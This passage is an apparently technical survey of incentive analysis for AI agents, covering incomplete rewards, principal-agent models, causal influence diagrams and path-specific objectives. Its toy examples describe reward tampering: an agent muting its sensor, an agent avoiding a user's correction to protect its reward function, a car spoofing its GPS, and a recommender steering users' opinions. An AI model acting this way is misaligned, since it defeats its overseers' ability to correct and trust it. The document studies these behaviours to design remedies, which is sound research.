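The bound is no help if the agent's errors can grow without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how this can happen when a reward covers only some of the attributes that a principal cares about. Their model makes four main assumptions:

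- The principal's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The agent keeps changing the world until its reward approaches the highest feasible level.

The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase its reward.

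How bad this is depends on the floor. As an invented example, suppose a delivery company can trade speed against care one for one, so that speed + care ≤ 0, where zero is an ordinary level of each. The principal's utility is −exp(−speed) − exp(−care), which means that each further drop in an attribute hurts more than the last. The company starts out slow and careful, and rewards its agent for speed alone:

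| Speed | Care | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −148 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,026 |

The agent helps at first because the company was too slow. It then undoes the whole improvement and does great harm. The lower the minimum level of care, the larger the eventual loss.

The second theorem gives the general condition, which is both necessary and sufficient. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states in which the principal's utility is at least u must be compact. Here, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming either infeasible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u and any incomplete reward that increases with the attributes it covers, a low enough floor on one omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends up at or below u. The condition would fail if the principal's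 utility were speed + care, because each unit of speed gained would make up for the unit of care lost, and the agent could continue forever without doing any harm.

The theorem therefore applies when the principal won't accept unlimited amounts of one good in place of another and the agent can push the trade-off very far. A vehicle that can only choose between two roads can't cause an unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designer rewards, the designer's utility eventually falls below its starting level.

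The first of the two remedies they analyse is to make the agent hold the omitted attributes at their original levels. Any gain in a suitable reward then also benefits the principal, but it is hard to make an agent protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to update the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes the principal currently cares about most, measured by the utility gained per unit of resources. In the example, the company would reward speed at first and stop the agent once speed and care were both zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small updates help if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If the agent might be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state.

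Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the principal's preferences a fixed reward must contain to be safe with a highly capable agent. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V₀)

V† is the lowest acceptable average value. V₀ is roughly what the agent would achieve with a reward chosen without knowing the principal's preferences. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome for which this chance is highest. With V† = 0.5, V₀ = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, the reward must contain about four billion bits of information.

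This result assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences have more structure, since someone who dislikes one broken parcel will probably dislike the next. A second version of the theorem lets groups of outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement will remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. They also prove that a reward containing very little information can still be useful if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it.

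### Trusting an agent with one problem or with any problem

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* compares the outcome a principal would achieve alone to the outcome an agent would achieve. The comparison depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the options and problems available to it.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides herself, she should open it, for an average of 2. She could instead let Bob decide, who first looks into a different box and learns one amount that hers doesn't contain. If he shared her values, this information would raise her average to 2.33.

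But Bob's values differ from Alice's. With equal probability, he either gets 4 more than she does from opening the box or 3 less. In the first case he always opens it, so his information is wasted. In the second he opens it only if he has seen the −5 elsewhere, and misses some good chances. Alice's average falls to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Bob's information is worth 0.33 to her, but his different values cost her 0.42. (The paper uses a scoring rule, and its printed total omits two of Bob's gains, but the conclusion is the same.)

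Alice needed to consider only one problem, but a principal who is willing to let an agent handle any problem must meet a much stricter condition. Suppose the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and values. The paper proves that whenever the principal would then strictly prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too.

The proof shows that for any disagreement between principal and agent, there is a problem the principal should not delegate. If an agent with certain beliefs and values would pick one option and the principal would prefer another, we can construct a problem that offers only those two options when the agent has those beliefs and values. In all other cases, the choice in that problem makes no difference. For example, the vehicle with the 3-point motorway bonus makes no mistakes in the original delivery problem, where the back road is better by 5.24 points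 in heavy traffic. It would choose wrongly on another pair of roads where the back road was better by only 2 points, and even a smaller bonus would cause a mistake in some problem.

Differences in belief can also be harmless within a narrow class of problems. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, equally often. The principal thinks this is far too cautious, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. If the principal has no other information, they can safely let the forecaster decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. At a price of 50 cents, the principal expects the forecaster to buy only when it will rain, for an average gain of 25 cents. At 90 cents the forecaster never buys, although a principal who had heard the 60% forecast would. Delegating still loses nothing in this case, since without the forecast the principal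 wouldn't buy at that price either.

An agent with more options than the principal can be worth using even if it is misaligned. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from those three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but the average payoff is about 0.67 for Alice's boxes and 1.90 for Bob's. Alice would therefore gain by delegating even if Bob charged her 1 per decision. Extra options can also do harm, as they did when the delivery vehicle became able to mute its shock sensor. To apply the framework, a principal must estimate which problems and options a capable agent will encounter, including some that no person has faced.

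### Agents as players in a game

A designer can choose a machine's reward, but a contractor has their own interests and will respond to whatever the principal does. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) extends influence diagrams to such cases. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision node and each value node belongs to one player, and a player's payoff is the sum of that player's value nodes.

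Since each player's best strategy may depend on the others', the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium may be worse for everyone than another outcome. For example, the two van drivers are in a Nash equilibrium when both go to the south gate for 60 points, even though meeting at the north gate would earn 100.

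Koller and Milch use the graph to find which decisions an analyst can solve separately. One decision strategically relies on another if the best policy for the first can depend on the policy used at the second. In their example, a homeowner who wants an ocean view considers poisoning a neighbour's tree. The neighbour can see whether the tree is sick but not whether it was poisoned, and can call a tree doctor. The homeowner then decides whether to build a patio.

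The homeowner's decision about the poison relies on the neighbour's policy, because the neighbour might call a tree doctor, who might save the tree. The neighbour's decision doesn't rely on the homeowner's policy, because once the neighbour knows whether the tree is sick, its chance of survival doesn't depend on whether someone poisoned it.

A version of d-separation tests whether decision D can rely on decision D′. The analyst adds an extra parent to D′ to represent the policy used there. D can rely on D′ only if, given D and its parents, an active trail connects this extra node to a value node that belongs to D's owner and is a descendant of D. The connection can remain even when a player sees the other player's move. In a simple card game, a player who sees an opponent bet still needs to know the opponent's policy to work out what the bet reveals about the cards.

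If the decisions don't rely on each other in a loop, the analyst can solve them one at a time. In the tree example, the analyst solves the tree doctor's decision first, then the patio decision, then the poison decision. Decisions that rely on each other must be solved together, but these groups may be small. Koller and Milch tested the method on a game in which landowners along a new road choose what to build. With 34 landowners, the game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endpoints, but their program found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes.

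*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) generalises the test to show which chance nodes' probabilities can affect a player's best policy. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the diagrams to groups of learning agents.

### The economists' principal-agent problem

Ross (1973) sets out the standard agency problem in economics, in which the principal and the agent each have their own utility function. With a hidden action, it has five nodes in a multi-agent influence diagram:

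- **Contract** is the principal's decision and sets a payment for each outcome.
- **Effort** is the agent's decision, with an arc from Contract because the agent has read it.
- **Outcome** is a chance node with an arc from Effort.
- **Principal's payoff** has arcs from Contract and Outcome.
- **Agent's payoff** has arcs from Contract, Outcome and Effort.

The principal can't see how hard the agent works, so the payment can depend only on the outcome. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The agent sees the contract itself, so the Effort decision doesn't rely on the principal's policy. The Contract decision does rely on the agent's policy, so the analyst first works out how the agent would respond to each contract and then finds the best contract for the principal.

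Suppose a project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if a contractor works hard and 0.4 otherwise. The contractor dislikes risk, so their payoff is the square root of the payment, minus 1 if they work hard. They can get a payoff of 4 elsewhere, and they work hard if they are indifferent between doing so and not.

If the principal could see effort, a fixed payment of 25 for hard work would be enough, because it would give the contractor a utility of √25 − 1 = 4. The principal would keep 80 − 25 = 55 on average. When effort is hidden, a fixed payment gives the contractor no reason to work hard. The cheapest contract that does give a reason pays 30.25 for success and 9 for failure, which averages 26. The principal pays 1 more on average to compensate the contractor for the risk.

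### Holmström's informativeness principle

Better evidence of effort can reduce this cost. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for imperfect information to improve on a contract based on the outcome alone. In the version given by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under different levels of effort. The signal is therefore worthless if

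P(signal | outcome, effort) = P(signal | outcome)

Suppose the principal can also check a site log, which is satisfactory with probability 0.8 if the contractor works hard and 0.4 otherwise. For a given level of effort, the log is independent of the project's outcome. The best contract then pays about 27.6 if the project succeeds and the log is satisfactory, 23.4 if only one of these is true, and 5.4 if neither is. The average payment falls from 26 to about 25.3. A second report that repeated the outcome with random errors would not reduce the average payment.

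*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the informativeness principle as one of the few general results about moral hazard and notes its influence on research into executive pay. Holmström's original version relied on a simplifying assumption about how to find the agent's best level of effort.

Structural alignment has the same mathematical form, with the principal's attributes replacing the signal, the reward's attributes replacing the outcome, and the agent's observations and choices replacing effort. But the two conditions have different purposes. A reward must account for the parcel's condition because the principal cares about it and the vehicle can affect it. The principal doesn't care about the site log, which belongs in the contract only as evidence of effort.

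The value of that evidence also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average payoff. If the contractor were risk-neutral and able to bear losses, the principal could make the payment depend heavily on success without paying extra for the risk, and the site log would add nothing. A machine that maximises expected reward is risk-neutral about its reward, and its designer gives up nothing by awarding it points. It will still take the wrong road if its reward leaves out the parcel's condition. Structural alignment is therefore useful even where Holmström's principle gives no reason to add a signal.

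### Objective functions for design teams

Engineers who build complex systems face a similar choice when they delegate parts of the design to teams. They usually give each team requirements, such as a maximum weight, while value-driven design gives it an objective function to maximise. Suppose one team would have to spend $1 million to save its last kilogram and another could save a kilogram for $10,000. Fixed weight limits may force the first team to spend the million, but if both teams' objective functions deduct $50,000 per kilogram, only the second will make the saving. *A Principal-Agent Model of Systems Engineering Processes with Application to Satellite Design* (2019) cites work by Paul Collopy and colleagues showing that requirements create conflicts between subsystems and losses for the whole system. Shapiro later worked with Collopy and Raymond Levitt on a study that used artificial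 agents to model engineering organisations, according to a project report on the grant database Grantome. Vermillion and Malak (2020), in *An investigation on requirement and objective allocation strategies using a principal–agent model*, analyse the choice for one principal and one agent who has specialist knowledge and incurs costs in doing the work. They find that requirements can give the principal more value than an objective function, even though the principal learns less from the agent. Relaxing the model's assumptions can reverse this result.

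## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram

The delivery vehicle muted its shock sensor because a low reading raised its reward. A designer could have seen this possibility in the graph before assigning any numbers, because one arrow ran from the vehicle's choice to the reading and another ran from the reading to the reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have developed exact tests for finding such possibilities from the graph.

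In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked what an agent that makes one decision would benefit from observing and what it would benefit from influencing. Decision analysts had long asked these questions to advise people, but Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a machine would do if it maximised a given reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) added a concept for the events an agent responds to and another for the influence its own options give it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) combined the two lines of work.

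### Structural causal influence models

A causal influence diagram is an influence diagram whose arcs, other than those into decisions, stand for causal effects. Its value nodes contain the agent's reward, which this literature calls utility. The diagram alone is enough for the tests, but defining an incentive requires a fuller model that fixes what would have happened under a different choice. This structural causal influence model has four parts:

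- a causal influence diagram in which every node has a finite set of possible values
- a random disturbance for each node
- a function for each chance node and value node, which gives its value from its parents and its disturbance
- a probability distribution under which the disturbances are independent of each other

The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy, after which the disturbances determine the value of every variable. In the delivery problem, for example, Arrival's disturbance could be a whole number from 1 to 100, with each number equally likely. The parcel is on time if the number is at most 95 on the back road, at most 90 on the motorway in light traffic, and at most 10 on the motorway in heavy traffic. If the number is 93 and traffic is light, a parcel sent by motorway is late but would have been on time by the back road.

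Howard canonical form also supports such comparisons, but only for the effects of decisions, and *Agent Incentives* shows that this isn't always enough. Suppose the back road always jolts the parcel and the motorway never does. A modeller could then draw an arc from Route to Reading and leave out the one from Jolts to Reading, because the route determines whether the parcel is jolted. The diagram could be in canonical form and give the right probabilities for every policy, but it would wrongly imply that the vehicle could gain nothing by preventing jolts.

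### Four kinds of incentive

For a single decision D and total reward R, *Agent Incentives* defines four concepts:

- **Value of information.** A quantity X that D doesn't affect has value of information if the best attainable expected reward is higher with an arc from X to D than without it.
- **Response incentive.** There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the disturbances, forcing X to some value would change the option the agent takes.
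- **Value of control.** X has value of control if the agent could expect more reward by also choosing the function that determines X from its parents and disturbance.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** Write R[X_d] for the reward if X took the value it would have had under option d, while the agent's actual choice determined everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some option d and some set of observations o, E(R[X_d] | o) ≠ E(R | o) under every optimal policy.

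The graphical tests use the minimal reduction of the diagram, which is the diagram without the informational arcs that come from non-requisite observations. An observation is non-requisite if d-separation shows that it is useless for the decision.

| Concept | The graph admits it if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information of X | After adding an arc from X to D, D and its other parents do not d-separate X from the value nodes downstream of D |
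| Response incentive on X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control of X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a value node |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | The diagram has a directed path from D to a value node that passes through X |

A variable can have value of control without an instrumental control incentive, and Traffic is an example. Clearing the motorway would be worth 7.92 points to a vehicle with an aligned reward and no traffic report, so Traffic has value of control. But no path leads from Route to Traffic, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

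A response incentive can be good or bad. A designer would usually want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button and would not want it to respond to an applicant's race.

### What soundness and completeness mean

A graph admits an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the graph produces it. A test is sound if no graph that fails it admits the incentive, and complete if every graph that passes it does. A sound and complete test therefore rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone can rule it out. *Agent Incentives* proves both properties for all four tests.

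For value of information, soundness is easier to prove than completeness. If the agent's choice and its other observations d-separate X from the rewards the agent can affect, then learning X doesn't change the expected reward of any option. The agent can therefore act as if X always had the same value without losing expected reward.

To prove completeness, we have to construct a problem in which X is useful. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, summarise the construction with coin tosses. If the graph passes the test, it contains a directed path from D to some value node and an active trail from X to that node. Suppose first that no arrows meet head-to-head on the trail. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss. The nodes along the trail carry that result to the value node, and the nodes on the path from D carry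 the agent's choice there. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees X always earns 1, while one that doesn't earns 0.5 on average.

If arrows meet head-to-head, the trail might be X → W ← S → Reward, where the agent observes W. For example, X and S could be separate coin flips, with W recording whether they match and the agent earning 1 for naming S. W is useless by itself, but an agent that knows both W and X can work out S. The same reasoning applies repeatedly along longer trails.

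This construction is necessary because the completeness theorem for d-separation shows only that X and the reward can be dependent. An agent may prefer the same option whatever X is, even if X affects how much reward it gets. According to *Agent Incentives*, Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 missed this step.

### Predicting students' grades

In the first main example of *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' university grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and the quality of their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these.

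High school is a requisite observation and gender isn't, so the minimal reduction keeps the arc from High school to Predicted grade and drops the one from Gender. The reduced graph contains the path Race → High school → Predicted grade. The original graph therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

A decision is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had their race been different and everything unaffected by race stayed the same. *Agent Incentives* proves that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on the protected attribute. A badly trained model could also discriminate by gender, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

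The university can remove the response incentive by withholding the applicant's school from the model. Suppose half of the applicants come from a school whose students average 70 at university and half from one whose students average 60. A model without the school as an input should predict 65 for everyone, which adds 25 to the average squared error.

Withholding the school creates a different risk. Race had no value of information while the model could see the school, but now it does. If another input is correlated with race, the model will have an incentive to use that input.

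An agent's incentives depend on its objective as well as its inputs. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a 1975 study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. They compare two imaginary universities that both use applicants' choice of department in admissions. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other secretly wants to change the balance between men and women. The arrows into the decision are the same in both diagrams, but gender can have value of information only for the second university.

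### Recommending posts

The other main example is a system that chooses a series of posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. It uses a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can change those opinions, which then affect the clicks:

Posts → Influenced opinions → Clicks

This path admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Suppose the system shows two posts, and the user clicks on local news with probability 0.3 and on an angry political post with probability 0.2. Seeing one angry post makes the user angrier and raises the chance of a click on the next one to 0.6. Two local news posts get 0.6 clicks on average and two angry ones get 0.8, so the system shows the angry posts. They would have got only 0.4 if the user's opinions had stayed the same, so showing them is the best policy only because it changes the user.

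The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The prediction is 0.6 for local news and 0.4 for angry posts, so the system shows local news. The "influenced opinions" node no longer has a path to the reward. The system still has an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks, which is what the designer wants.

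The remedy works only if the model predicts clicks for the user as they were before seeing the posts. If the model were trained on whole sessions, it might predict 0.8 clicks for two angry posts because it had learned the posts' effect on users. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone.

A system that answers questions raises a similar problem. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. The path Answer → World → Reward therefore allows an incentive to issue self-fulfilling predictions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward if the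 answer was correct. Heads removes the arc from World to Reward, and tails removes the arc from Answer to World, so the full path never exists.

### What the vehicle could gain by learning or influencing

A vehicle rewarded only for punctuality gains nothing from the traffic report, but we can't learn this from the graph. The graph contains the chain Traffic → Arrival → Reward, so it admits value of information for Traffic. The same graph applies if roadworks cut the back road's chance of punctual arrival to 0.6, but then the vehicle should take the motorway only in light traffic, and the report raises its chance of being on time from 0.7 to 0.825.

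The graph does show that the vehicle has no use for a label saying whether the parcel contains glass, whatever the numbers are. The contents affect only the parcel's condition, which has no path to the reward.

When the designer adds the shock reading to the reward, the path Route → Reading → Reward admits an instrumental control incentive on the reading. The incentive exists when the reward gives one point for punctuality and one for a low reading. A vehicle that can't see the traffic and can't mute the sensor does best on the motorway, where it earns 1.68 points on average. If the reading were what it would be on the back road, but the parcel still arrived as it does by motorway, the average would fall to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

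The designer intended this incentive, since the vehicle was supposed to lower the reading by avoiding jolts. Once it can mute the sensor, it can also lower the reading directly. The following table compares the paths to the vehicle's reward with the paths to the principal's utility:

| Quantity | On a path from Route to Reward? | On a path from Route to Utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Yes | Yes |
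| Jolts | Yes | Yes |
| Reading | Yes | No |
| Condition | No | Yes |

The vehicle can increase its reward by changing the reading, even when this doesn't benefit the principal. It has no incentive to influence the parcel's condition, although its choice of road affects it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its reward. In that sense, the vehicle breaks parcels unintentionally.

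Even a vehicle with aligned rewards and no mute switch has no incentive to improve the parcel's condition except by lowering the reading. Unbreakable packaging would be worth 10.88 points to the principal when there is no traffic report, but it would add nothing to the vehicle's reward until the designer recalculated what a high reading means.

### Reward tampering

An agent tampers with its reward if it interferes with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input.

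Tampering with the function is possible when an agent can affect the program that calculates its future rewards, or the feedback that people use to correct that program. The open path is

Action → Later reward function → Reward

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

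One way to close the path is to have the agent score all its plans with its current reward function, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Changing the later function then brings no direct gain. However, an indirect path may remain, because the later function determines the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so that its later actions will still serve its current reward function. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no such reason to protect it, so it accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds.

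Another design makes the reward depend on what the user actually wants, which the agent can't change. The user's feedback is then only evidence of those wishes. Every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. This agent can plan ahead for what it might learn, but it depends on the designer's assumptions about how feedback reflects the user's wishes. The incentive to seek information can also be dangerous, for example if it leads the agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

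A third design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent's actual behaviour can't change that function. The agent still has to predict how the user would have responded, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram, and a designer could easily overlook an arrow that belongs there. For instance, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if other people can inspect the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

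Muting the shock sensor is tampering with the input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The path is Action → Sensor's accuracy → Observation → Reward. They show that a reward based on the full history of observations and actions can prevent this if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task. The delivery vehicle's designer used a simple version of this remedy, recording the muting and lowering the reward for muted trips.

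The reward can also depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. A vehicle that knows it muted the sensor should still believe that a parcel has a 30% chance of breaking on the back road, so muting the sensor would no longer raise its reward. But the reward function must interpret the agent's internal state correctly, and the agent must have no incentive to alter the model that forms its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if it would keep using its current model.

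None of these designs ensures that the reward matches the principal's utility, so a vehicle rewarded for punctuality will still take the back road even if it can't tamper with its reward.

### More than one decision

Many AI systems make a sequence of decisions. Nilsson and Lauritzen's procedure, which deletes non-requisite arcs until none remain, also works for these systems and never removes a useful observation. A diagram is soluble if optimising each decision once, in the right order, gives the best strategy. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that, in such diagrams, every chance node still observed after the deletions is useful for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

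The result does not cover observations of earlier decisions. Suppose two drivers must meet at the same gate, and the second driver can see where the first has gone. The test doesn't rule out a benefit from seeing this, but the best plan could send both drivers to the north gate, so the observation has no value whatever the payoffs are.

An earlier decision can be worth observing when it carries information. Suppose one of two gates is open, each with equal probability, and only a scout can see which. The scout drives to the open gate, and the driver of a delivery van sees where the scout went. The delivery is worth 100 if the van reaches the open gate and nothing otherwise. The driver always earns 100 by following the scout, but would earn only 50 on average without seeing where the scout went.

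This example has the same graph as one analysed by Carey and colleagues. The graph isn't soluble, because the meaning of the scout's move depends on the scout's policy. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that covers such diagrams. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but nobody has yet shown whether the whole test is complete.

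*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the underlying models to decisions that recur indefinitely. The extended models can include how an agent forms memories, so they can represent an agent that has to give something up to remember better. They are meant mainly for simulating economic and computing systems, and the paper doesn't add new tests for incentives.

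### Path-specific objectives

A designer can leave selected effects out of an agent's objective instead of redesigning what the agent observes or how it earns reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for parts of the world they call delicate, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to specify a good reward for these parts, and an agent could easily harm them by deliberately influencing them.

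Let Z be the delicate quantity. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how Z would develop after it. The agent then scores each action a by

E(R[a, Z_default])

which is the expected reward if Z developed as under the default action while everything else responded to a. In the graph, this amounts to deleting the paths from the decision to Z. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

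For the delivery vehicle, the designer could treat the sensor's on–off state as delicate and make "on" the default. A trip by the back road with the sensor muted would then earn what it would have earned with the sensor working, an average of 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35 points. The motorway still earns 1.68, so the vehicle takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the designer had remembered to subtract 11 points for pushing, the agent's total would have been −1. An agent that scores its options as if the person stayed on the path goes the long way. If a random error pushes the person into the river anyway, this agent takes the short way, because it still responds to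 the world as it is. A penalty for pushing would solve this simple case, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

They also tested it in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. By design, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by making good recommendations. They compared three ways of estimating how preferences would otherwise develop:

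- simulate them under a random recommendation policy
- apply a simple rule for how they normally change
- hold them at their starting values

All three slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy. The earlier remedy, predicting clicks from a fixed model of the user's opinions, is the special case in which preferences are held fixed.

But preferences still changed. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because users saw more of the same topics. Removing the incentive to influence something is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face many attempts to influence them, but they also note that the posts that interest a user most might be the ones that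 radicalise them. Proving stability in advance is an open problem, although an experiment can show that something is not stable.

The calculation also requires knowing how Z would have developed under the default action while everything else responded to a different action. When effects extend over several steps, a designer generally can't learn this from experiments alone. The designer can calculate it in a simulation, but otherwise has to make further assumptions.

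### Weak incentives, imperfect agents and wrong graphs

Because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. *Agent Incentives* also notes that the criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives. A reward of a hundredth of a point for a low reading passes the same test as a reward of 100 points, because the criteria apply whatever the numbers are. A designer who knows the numbers can calculate the size of an incentive directly, as in the comparison of 1.68 and 1.1 points for the shock reading.

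The tests are about optimal policies, and a weak agent may never discover how to exploit an open path. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that their analysis matters mainly for agents that can use the opportunities it reveals. Closing a path still works as an agent becomes more capable, but a password or a locked case may not.

A capable agent might also have learned to pursue something other than the reward in the diagram. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including some whose answers its developers can't check. An honest system reports what it believes, but another system might give whatever answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems can earn full reward, and their answers may differ only later. Friedl and colleagues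 prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce the other system, and it doesn't cover methods that examine how a system works internally.

The tests also assume that the diagram is correct. Suppose a company retrains its otherwise fixed model of a user's opinions every week on that user's latest clicks. This week's posts change the user's opinions and therefore the clicks, which change the retrained model and its click predictions for next week. If the system maximises reward over several weeks, it again has an incentive to influence the user, but a diagram of a single week doesn't include the path that creates this incentive. *Agent Incentives* replies that designers often know the important arrows because they chose the objective and the agent's inputs. Here the company also chose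 the retraining schedule, so an engineer who knew the schedule could add the missing path to the diagram.

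## Drawing the diagram of a trained AI system

A decision analyst learns what belongs in the diagram by interviewing the decision maker, but nobody can interview a trained AI system in quite the same way. Its designers know which reward they used in training, but the system may have learned to pursue something else. A diagram with the training reward as its value node would then misrepresent the system's goal. Experiments are another way to find the decision and value nodes.

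### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is also optimal in a sense, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

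An awkward consequence of the definition is that Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy is fixed after training and only retraining in a changed environment would alter it.

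Some systems can adapt without retraining. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system that learns, after training, that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A capable system would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements. By the adaptation test, such a system can be an agent in its own right.

### Mechanism nodes and a mouse

To turn the definition into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues pair every node in the diagram with a mechanism node, which determines how the original node depends on its parents. A decision node's mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

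In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips on ice to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The diagram is Choice → Position → Cheese, where the last node is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Position's mechanism is the chance of slipping, and Cheese's mechanism is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

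| Change to a mechanism | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

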